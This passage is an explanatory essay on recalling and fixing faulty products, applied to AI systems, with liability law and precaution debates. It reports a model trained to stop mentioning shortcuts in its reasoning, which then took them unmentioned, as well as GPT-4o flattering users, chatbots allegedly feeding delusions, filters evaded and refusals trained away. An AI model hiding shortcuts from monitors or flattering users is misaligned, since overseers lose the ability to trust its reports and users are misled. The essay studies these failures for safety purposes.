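An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart back into rhythm through a wire called a lead. In October 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads because too many were breaking. A broken lead can give a patient repeated, unnecessary shocks or fail to deliver a lifesaving one. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), a letter to doctors, reported about 268,000 implanted leads, 665 confirmed fractures and five deaths to which a fracture may have contributed.

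Medtronic asked doctors to return unused leads, but its panel of independent physicians advised against removing working leads, except in unusual cases. Scar tissue attaches a lead to the vein and the heart, which makes removal dangerous. Published studies found that 1.4% to 7.3% of removals led to death or further surgery. At those rates, removing every lead would have caused major complications in about 3,800 to 19,600 patients.

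Leaving the leads in place seemed less dangerous than removing them. After 30 months, 97.7% of them were still working, compared with 99.1% of an older Medtronic model. Across 268,000 patients, that difference would mean about 3,800 extra failures, most of them not fatal, but it was not yet statistically significant. Doctors reprogrammed the defibrillators to warn patients when the lead's electrical behaviour changed. This gave patients a better chance of reaching a doctor in time, but it did not repair the weak wire in the heart.

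Later evidence supported this caution. DiMarco's *Management of Recalled ICD Leads* summarises a Canadian survey of 6,237 Fidelis leads, about 5% of which failed in roughly 40 months. Surgeons operated on 469 patients to replace or supplement the lead. Of these operations, 14.5% led to complications, half of them major, and two patients died. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* cites one death in 308 removals at another centre.

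People can come to depend on a faulty AI system. For example, if a building has dismissed its caretakers and dismantled its old alarm panel, switching off the maintenance agent may leave nobody watching the alarms. The developer should therefore require a working fallback before installing the agent, because it will be too late to arrange one on the day of the recall.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

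Medical devices that use AI, most of which help doctors read scans, give some direct evidence of how often AI products need recalling. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days on the market.

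| Was there a clinical study of the device? | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were recalled three times as often, but the difference shrinks once Ren and colleagues adjust for other features of the devices. After adjustment, devices with no information about a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio, runs from 0.84 to 3.52. It includes 1, which would mean no difference. For a typical device, the predicted chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals around those two figures overlap almost entirely.

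The clearest result is that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. After adjustment, the recall rate for products with a device was still about 4.5 times as high (interval 1.9 to 10.7).

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link between recalls and missing evidence. Of the 950 devices in their sample, 60 had been recalled. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Neither paper can show that a clinical study would have prevented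 a recall, though both results suggest it.

Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of the 182 recalls, some of which were for the same device, began within a year of the device's clearance. At the end of the study, 59% of the recalls were still open, and 20 had been open for more than three years. An open recall means that nobody has formally confirmed the correction, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a dangerous device is still in use.

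The low overall recall rate is not good evidence that the other devices are safe. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching safety report in either of the databases they searched, so a doctor who checked those databases would have found no warning. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only three of the 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025 to a trial that measured results such as deaths or strokes. If nobody measures whether patients do worse, a harmful device may never be recalled.

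Implants deserve particular attention because they are hard to remove. Windecker, Baj and colleagues, who compiled the data that Ren and colleagues used, found only six AI-enabled implants (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025). Manufacturers had recalled two of them. Six is too few to estimate a recall rate, but it would be reasonable to demand stronger evidence before implanting such a device.

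### Flying on while Boeing prepared a fix

When a fault is found before a fix is ready, somebody has to decide whether people can keep using the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced this decision after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. According to a briefing from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), another crew had similar problems on the aircraft's previous flight but landed safely.

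On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals so that pilots would recognise the problem and know how to respond. It did not ground the aircraft. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA staff estimated on 3 December that if Boeing never corrected the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate took the new instructions into account and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly.

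The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the first crash, which brought the fleet to 387. It was aiming to redesign the software by 12 April, according to a government inspector's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020). On 10 March, before that work was finished, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

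A rough calculation suggests why seven more months of flying could have seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years come to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months add up to 233 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before July was about 2%. This assumes that one in 100 pilots would respond wrongly. If half did, there would be 1.2 crashes on average over the same period.

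The FAA had little reason to be confident in the lower figure. One of the two crews known to have faced the problem had crashed, although neither had received the new instructions. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. Aerospace America reports that the agency's head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision not to ground the aircraft on the grounds that the agency had believed its instructions to pilots were enough.

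The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months from 13 March 2019. The repair grew to include much more than a change to MCAS. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) mentions seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight-control computers at once. The FAA audited that software, had airline crews test the workload, flew the aircraft itself, and took advice from experts who had no part in the original approval. Without the second crash, Boeing might have installed a narrower fix and considered the problem solved.

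According to HSToday, the government inspector later recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and that it revise its method of estimating risk. Both steps are sensible for AI developers too. A developer that keeps a faulty system running should write down how many people it expects to be hurt before the fix, and which assumption affects that number most.

The developer should also be wary of interim measures that depend on people catching the fault every time. If the maintenance agent's developer emails building managers to ask them to double-check muted alarms, it relies on them much as the FAA relied on pilots. Until the repair is ready, blocking the agent from muting alarms would protect tenants even if no manager read the email.

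### A confident fix for the wrong fault

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for protection that its predecessor had provided partly in hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

After the second accident, in Canada, the manufacturer could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected a small switch that reported the position of a turntable, and they changed the design. In September 1985 the company told customers that its analysis indicated an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

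That December, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed burns after treatment. The staff later explained that, after such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned. They had also been told that there were no other incidents. The company's claim itself did harm by leading people to dismiss this injury.

*The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that the company may have calculated its figure by combining the failure rate of the switch with those of other safety features. Such a calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and this one left out the software, where the fault lay.

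In spring 1986 the machine gave overdoses to two patients in Texas. The hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the failure, which occurred when the operator corrected an on-screen entry very quickly. The following January a different software error caused another overdose at the hospital in Yakima. In February 1987 the manufacturer announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner note that this protects against a wide range of hardware and software faults. Because the circuit works even if nobody has identified the fault, it was a better fix than correcting one error at a time.

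### Recalls of driverless cars

In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over and clear the road after a side impact, which is a sensible rule for most collisions but not when somebody is under the car.

Cruise stopped all its driverless trips two days after California suspended its permits. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the fault. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding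 the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo's recent recalls show how fast a remote update can be. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, dates the decision by Waymo's safety board to 8 June. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driving itself by 29 June. It owns all the cars, so it did not have to find thousands of owners and persuade them to visit a garage.

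Waymo can also restrict where its cars drive before a fix is ready. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* describes a recall of 3,791 vehicles after an empty car drove into floodwater. On faster roads, the software might slow the car for a flooded lane but not stop it. By 20 April 2026, about two weeks before it filed the recall, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on every affected vehicle, while still developing a permanent remedy. This is a better interim measure than the instructions to 737 MAX pilots, because it keeps cars away from the danger without requiring anyone to react in time.

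A fast update may not fix the problem. Waymo changed its software after the Austin school district complained about cars passing stopped school buses, but BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions five more violations after the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until the company could be sure they would obey the law. Waymo refused and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

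Waymo filed a recall in December, after all the affected cars had received the updated software. The regulator asked whether the recall was enough to solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer, who said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is relevant to whether Waymo should operate at all, but not to whether it had repaired this fault. Avoiding a few streets for an hour or two each day would have been a small burden on the company compared with the injury it might have prevented.

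Remote updates shorten only the repair time, which is one part of T in the earlier formula for the number of people injured before a fix. They do not help anyone notice the first injury sooner or work out its cause, and they cannot undo injuries that have already happened, such as those of the woman whom the Cruise car dragged.

Software updates can deliver a new fault to every machine at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer receive updates, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A developer should therefore send even an urgent fix to a small share of machines first, unless the old fault is so dangerous that the others would have to be switched off while they wait for the fix.

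### Withdrawing, filtering and retraining a model

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers has three main ways to respond to a fault.

| Response | What it changes | Usual speed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a version | Users return to an earlier version or lose the system | Hours or days | The earlier version may have faults of its own |
| Adding a filter | A separate program blocks some requests or answers | Hours or days | The model can still do harm if a request gets past the filter |
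| Retraining | The model itself responds differently | Often weeks | The change may cover only the cases in training, or cause new faults |

An advantage of withdrawal is that nobody needs to understand the fault first. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the updated model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, then took about a day to restore the previous version. It could investigate the cause afterwards. Developers can only go back if they have kept the earlier version working, along with everything it needs to run.

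To write a filter, the developer has to know what to block. xAI's filters could stop requests they recognised but missed those that used innocent-looking words such as "paint". Filters are also less useful for an agent, because each of its steps may look harmless on its own. Retraining can fix the problem more thoroughly, but it changes the product, so evidence from the old version counts for less.

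None of these methods works on copies that the developer doesn't control. A device recall depends on knowing who has the product, contacting them, and getting them to return it, change it or stop using it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file and copy it again without telling the developer. The copies run without any connection to the developer's servers, so the developer can't switch them off or force an update. Deleting the original file prevents new downloads from that page but leaves every existing copy intact.

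People modify published models and release the results under other names, so a fault can survive in products the original developer has never heard of. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out its filter, and further training can remove its learned refusals.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading. The developer of a published model can still warn people, release a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. These steps help users who want a safer model, but they don't protect people from users who prefer the old one. If the harm a model could do is irreversible, the developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough before publishing the weights.

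### A fix that hides the fault

Retraining can make a fault harder to see without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which this happened. Google had accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the reasoning the model writes out while working on a problem.

When training penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning, the shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model not to write about shortcuts, so anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would have mistakenly concluded that it had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

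The same thing could happen to the maintenance agent. Suppose its developer finds muted alarms by searching the agent's notes for phrases such as "faulty sensor, muted", and then trains the agent to stop writing such phrases. The agent might leave the alarms on, or it might mute them without noting it. The developer can find out by checking the alarms' own records, which the agent can't edit. A measure used to train a system is poor evidence that the training worked, so developers need a second measure that wasn't used in training.

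### Checks before the system returns

The developer should begin by making the old version fail again. A developer that can't do this may be repairing the wrong part, as the maker of the Therac-25 did. AI models often respond differently to the same input, so a single successful run of the new version is weak evidence that the fix works. Suppose the old agent mutes the alarm in 10% of replays of the night of the leak. If the fix made no difference, there would still be a 12% chance that the new agent wouldn't mute the alarm in any of 20 replays. The developer would need 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

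The next check is whether the fix works in cases that resemble the original one. These could include another make of sensor, a low battery, two alarms at once, or a leak that begins while a technician is cleaning the sensor. Somebody other than the engineers who retrained the agent should write these cases and keep them out of the training data. Otherwise the agent may pass because it has learned these particular cases.

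A fix can also cause new harm. An agent trained never to mute a carbon monoxide alarm may pass on every false one, and tenants woken five nights in a row may disconnect their alarms. The developer should count false and disconnected alarms as well as muted ones. It should also retest for faults it fixed earlier, since retraining can bring them back.

After the system returns to service, the developer has to monitor it for as long as the rule of three requires, and the alarms it handles in that time must include some that occur under the conditions that caused the failure. A fix for passing school buses can't be properly tested during the Christmas holidays, when few school buses run. If the agent failed in the hour after the clocks went back, the developer may have to recreate that hour or wait a year for the next one.

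Someone independent of the company should then decide whether the system returns, and how widely, because the company has usually lost money while the product was unavailable and its engineers want to believe that their repair worked. OpenAI made this decision itself when it restored limited access to its long-running model, whereas Boeing had to satisfy the FAA. For the maintenance agent, the city safety office could write the test cases, run them on the repaired version and read the alarm records directly. The office could keep the agent from controlling any carbon monoxide alarm until it passed.

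## Compensating the people a fix does not help

The woman in the flat needs care for the rest of her life, and retraining the maintenance agent does not pay for it. Because she has no contract with the developer or the building manager, she has to claim compensation under tort law, which applies even between strangers, or from a fund set up for people like her.

### What an injured outsider must prove

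To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this carelessness caused the injury. Following industry custom is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. An AI developer therefore can't excuse poor testing just by showing that its competitors test no better.

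Under strict product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. In the United States, both buyers and bystanders can generally claim, but they must show that the product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect injured them. Many states also require proof that a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. Claimants may also have to persuade the court that software is a product, and American courts have disagreed about whether it is.

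Either claim needs evidence, and the fix may have destroyed it. If the developer overwrote the old agent when retraining it, nobody can rerun it to see how the leak happened. The developer also holds the logs. The US Federal Rules of Evidence bar her from using the repair to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might hesitate to repair dangerous products if the repairs could be used against them that way. The reason is sensible, but the rule makes the old version and its logs more important. A developer should have to keep both whenever somebody may have been hurt.

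### The EU's new rules

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes this kind of claim easier. It covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the previous rules, from 1985. The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (Jones Day, 2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under them.

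Any person injured by a defective product can claim compensation, even if they never bought or used it, and the developer can't limit its liability to them by contract. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Invasion of privacy is not enough on its own, so a woman whose photograph Grok altered could claim under these rules only if she had also suffered one of those kinds of damage. Hugging Face could not claim at all, because it is a company.

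A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product keeps learning after sale and how it works with other products. If its purpose is to prevent damage, as with the directive's example of a smoke alarm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. The maintenance agent's developer could argue that its product only manages buildings and that the alarm worked. This argument is weak because the developer gave the agent the power to mute the alarm.

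The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations the court must also presume that part of her case is true unless the developer proves otherwise.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
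|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | It withholds the log from the night of the leak |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect | The agent keeps no log although the law requires one |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | A defect | The agent mutes an alarm during a real leak |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | A visitor suffers gas poisoning under a muted alarm |
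| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Proof would require explaining the inside of an AI model |

These presumptions work well when the developer controls the records, but they help only people who already suspect the software. The three-year limit for starting a case is more generous to victims who find out late, because it begins when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. But a claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

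Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. They can't if the defect came from software or updates under their control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A developer that introduces a fault by retraining its agent is therefore liable for the result. Issuing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. If the update substantially modifies the product, the ten-year period starts again.

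A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence matters particularly for iterative deployment, because the first victim of a new kind of failure may be the person whose injury reveals it. The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered using the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the company knew, so a developer that never tested the hour after the clocks go back could not rely on its own ignorance.

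Countries can restrict this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. A government that allows experimental AI releases has a good reason to exclude the defence for them, since otherwise the first people harmed by an unknown danger may not be compensated.

Harm during testing is another gap, because a manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That defence might cover a test that goes wrong before release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about responsibility for such harm. A separate directive on AI liability might have addressed some of these gaps, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025. Lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der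 Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Late national laws

Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many were far behind in August. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

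A country's delay in adopting the new law can hurt victims, because people generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Someone injured in the meantime would have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim might also be able to sue the state for the delay, but that would be a second difficult case.

### Lawsuits over violence by chatbot users

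In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then himself. That December her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California court. The estate alleges, though no court has found, that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions that his mother was conspiring against him, and that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model he used. It describes Adams as a third party who never used ChatGPT. The estate also complained that OpenAI would not hand over the full conversations, so it had to begin its case without the most important evidence.

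A similar case concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of a man who died in the shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The widow replies that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a ruling for the widow at this stage would not establish what ChatGPT did.

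An earlier Florida case suggests how a court might treat the free-speech defence. In May 2025 a federal judge let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective or had caused the death.

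Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him.

In all of these cases involving violence against others, a user's decision comes between the chatbot and the injury. American courts often ask whether the developer could have foreseen such a decision. Each publicised case makes the next one easier to foresee, so the first family may have the weakest claim even though the company learned the most from its loss. The EU directive is clearer on this point. If a defective product and another person's act both contribute to an injury, that act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The family would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to the death.

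### Funds that pay without proof of fault

Some victims can get compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The United States has run a compensation programme for vaccine injuries since 1988 and has had special rules for nuclear accidents since 1957.

| | Vaccine injury programme | Nuclear liability pool |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Vaccine makers and importers, through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | The reactor's insurer pays the first $500 million; then all large reactors share the cost, up to about $166 million each |
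| Who qualifies | People with serious injuries linked to a covered vaccine, including some who never received it | Anyone a nuclear accident injures, inside or outside the industry's customer base |
| What has a cap | Pain and suffering, and death benefits, at $250,000 each; not medical care | The industry's total liability, at about $16 billion per accident |
| Incentive to be careful | Weak, because safe and unsafe vaccines carry the same tax | Stronger, because every owner may pay for another's accident, but no owner pays for losses above the cap |

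The vaccine programme keeps a list of injuries and presumes that a vaccine caused them if they begin within a set time. For other injuries, the victim has to prove the cause. The law expressly covers people who caught polio from someone who had received the oral vaccine, so a parent infected while changing nappies could qualify. Victims must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. Since the tax does not reward a careful manufacturer, the system relies on regulators to keep vaccines safe.

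Reactor owners have more reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants. But Kierans and colleagues stress that the harm can exceed the liability cap. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, the pool would cover about a third, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

An AI fund could combine the two. Developers of agents that control safety alarms could pay a levy on each use, and the levy would rise after their products injured people or they failed an inspection. The fund would pay victims quickly and could recover the money from reckless developers. The visitor would only have to prove that an agent had muted the alarm and that the gas had injured her.

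### How much money a release needs

Suppose each permanent injury from the maintenance agent costs £5 million in care, lost earnings and other compensation. At full use, the earlier formula gave an average of 70 injuries before the fix, which would cost £350 million. Because the number of injuries varies so much, a fund of that size would often run out. The table shows how large a fund would be enough in about 19 releases out of 20.

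| Plan (all numbers invented) | Average injuries | Average cost | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, 6% of injuries reported | 70 | £350 million | £620 million |
| 1% of full use, 6% reported | about 50 | £250 million | £515 million |
| Full use, all injuries reported | 23 | £115 million | £155 million |
| 1% of full use, all reported | about 3 | £16 million | £20 million |

A developer that had to show before release that it could pay would have a strong financial reason to start small and improve reporting. Ordinary lawsuits give it a much weaker reason. If only the 6% of victims whose injuries are reported ever claim, the developer pays for about four injuries out of 70, or £21 million instead of £350 million. Once the fault is known, the fund's staff should therefore search the agent's logs for other muted alarms and contact the people who were in those flats.

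The calculation assumes that injuries happen independently. If the agent muted every alarm on the night the clocks went back and 10,000 people were injured, the cost would be £50 billion, far more than any of these funds could cover.

### Losses that nobody can pay for

Money can't undo the woman's brain damage, and when a victim dies, the compensation goes to other people. Awards may also be small if the victim had no dependants and earned little, so the amount a developer pays can be a poor measure of what the victim lost.

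A developer's assets also limit what it can pay. Suppose a company worth £1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the £50 billion disaster. The expected damage is £50 million, but the company can pay at most £1 billion, so its expected payment is only £1 million. A precaution that cost £10 million and halved the risk would prevent £25 million of expected damage but save the company only £500,000, so a company that cared only about profit would not take it.

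Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk and charge careless developers more. But insurers avoid risks they can't estimate, especially when one fault can produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can also run out of money, so someone else has to bear the largest losses. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, that compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent.

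### Weil's proposal

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts charge AI developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a system injures someone and the harm could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay compensation for the actual injury and punitive damages for the larger risk. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either. He would also hold developers strictly liable for unusually dangerous systems and make them carry insurance.

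Let q be the chance that a release causes a catastrophe, U the part of the loss that the developer and its insurers could not pay, and s the chance that the release leads to a smaller case that reveals the danger. To make the developer's expected payment equal the expected unpaid loss, the punitive damages in that case should be

D = qU/s

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe (q) is one in 100,000, the loss the developer could not pay for (U) is £1 trillion, and the chance of a smaller injury that leads to an award of damages (s) is 1%. The expected unpaid loss is £10 million, so the court would divide that by 1% and award £1 billion. A developer that expected such awards would spend money on preventing disasters it could never pay for. Damages should be highest where the same precautions would have prevented both the smaller injury and the catastrophe.

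The formula depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If q is really one in a million, the right award is £100 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. Weil can reply that a regulator deciding whether to allow the release would face the same uncertainty. But a regulator can use its own specialists and revise its estimate, whereas a jury hears only one case.

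American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Punitive damages of £1 billion would be 200 times compensation of £5 million. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused, which gives Weil's approach some support. But lawmakers would probably have to authorise awards this large and defend them in court.

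Large awards could also encourage developers to hide near misses or settle them secretly. The proposal works only if a smaller failure leads to a lawsuit before a catastrophe happens, somebody recognises what that failure reveals, and the developer can afford the damages.

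## Choosing between precaution and rules that adapt

Money cannot make up for some injuries, so a government has to decide what rule applies before anyone is hurt. Under the precautionary principle, a threat of serious harm can justify restricting a product before anyone proves it is harmful. Adaptive regulation lets people use the product sooner, with a plan to gather evidence and revise the rules.

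### What the precautionary principle requires

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, some much stricter than others. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN summit in 1992, bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government can still do nothing for other reasons, such as cost.

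A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed a stronger version of the precautionary principle in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Under the Wingspread statement, the people who want to carry out a risky activity, rather than the public, bear the burden of proof. Drug approval works much the same way.

The effect of moving the burden of proof to the developer depends on how much proof is required. No trial could show that the maintenance agent will never cause a death. If the developer only has to show that fewer than one alarm in a million leads to a death, three million alarms without a death would be enough. A rule that doesn't set a standard of proof could block almost every product or almost none.

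The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006. It uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People who always followed maximin would never cross a road, so Gardiner limits it to cases that meet three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable possible outcomes from the other options. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, so a regulator can't ban a product just because someone can imagine a disaster.

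The condition about gains is hard to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People who have those diseases care a great deal about the gains, so Gardiner's rule does not easily justify keeping such an AI from them.

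Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in 2014 for strict precaution against ruin, a loss so complete that nobody can recover and try again. If an activity has a chance p of causing ruin each time, the chance that it does so within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt carries a one in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 1,000 attempts is 63%. Earlier gains don't help, because ruin wipes them out. Taleb and colleagues reserve strict precaution for harm that can spread through a whole system. They opposed genetically modified crops but not nuclear power, because they considered nuclear accidents local.

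The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that p is above zero for a particular crop. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that approved modified crops were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Taleb could reply that ruin may come without warning. But ruin may also come without warning from many conventional activities, so he would still need a separate reason to think it is a realistic possibility.

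### Harm from restrictions

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. Restricting nuclear power may mean more pollution from coal. A slow drug regulator protects some patients from dangerous medicines, but others die waiting for good ones. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

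The same problem arises with the maintenance agent. A strong version of the principle forbids installing it because it might mute a real alarm, but also forbids keeping a human caretaker, who might do the same.

Gardiner can answer that his rule compares the worst outcomes of every option, including refusal. If refusal could also lead to disaster, that disaster counts against it. When the worst outcomes are equally bad, the rule provides no basis for choosing between the options, but it doesn't forbid them all.

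Daniel Steel gives a more practical answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a regulator must judge the precaution by the same standard as the product. If a bare possibility of death rules out the agent, it also rules out the caretaker, so the regulator might instead require a known way for the agent to fail and some evidence that it would fail more often than a person. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel would choose the least costly. Wiring the carbon monoxide alarms so that the agent can't mute them would pass easily, because it is cheap and creates no comparable danger.

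These replies keep the principle from forbidding everything, but applying it still requires a lot of judgement. Two regulators who both follow Steel could disagree about how much evidence should trigger a restriction.

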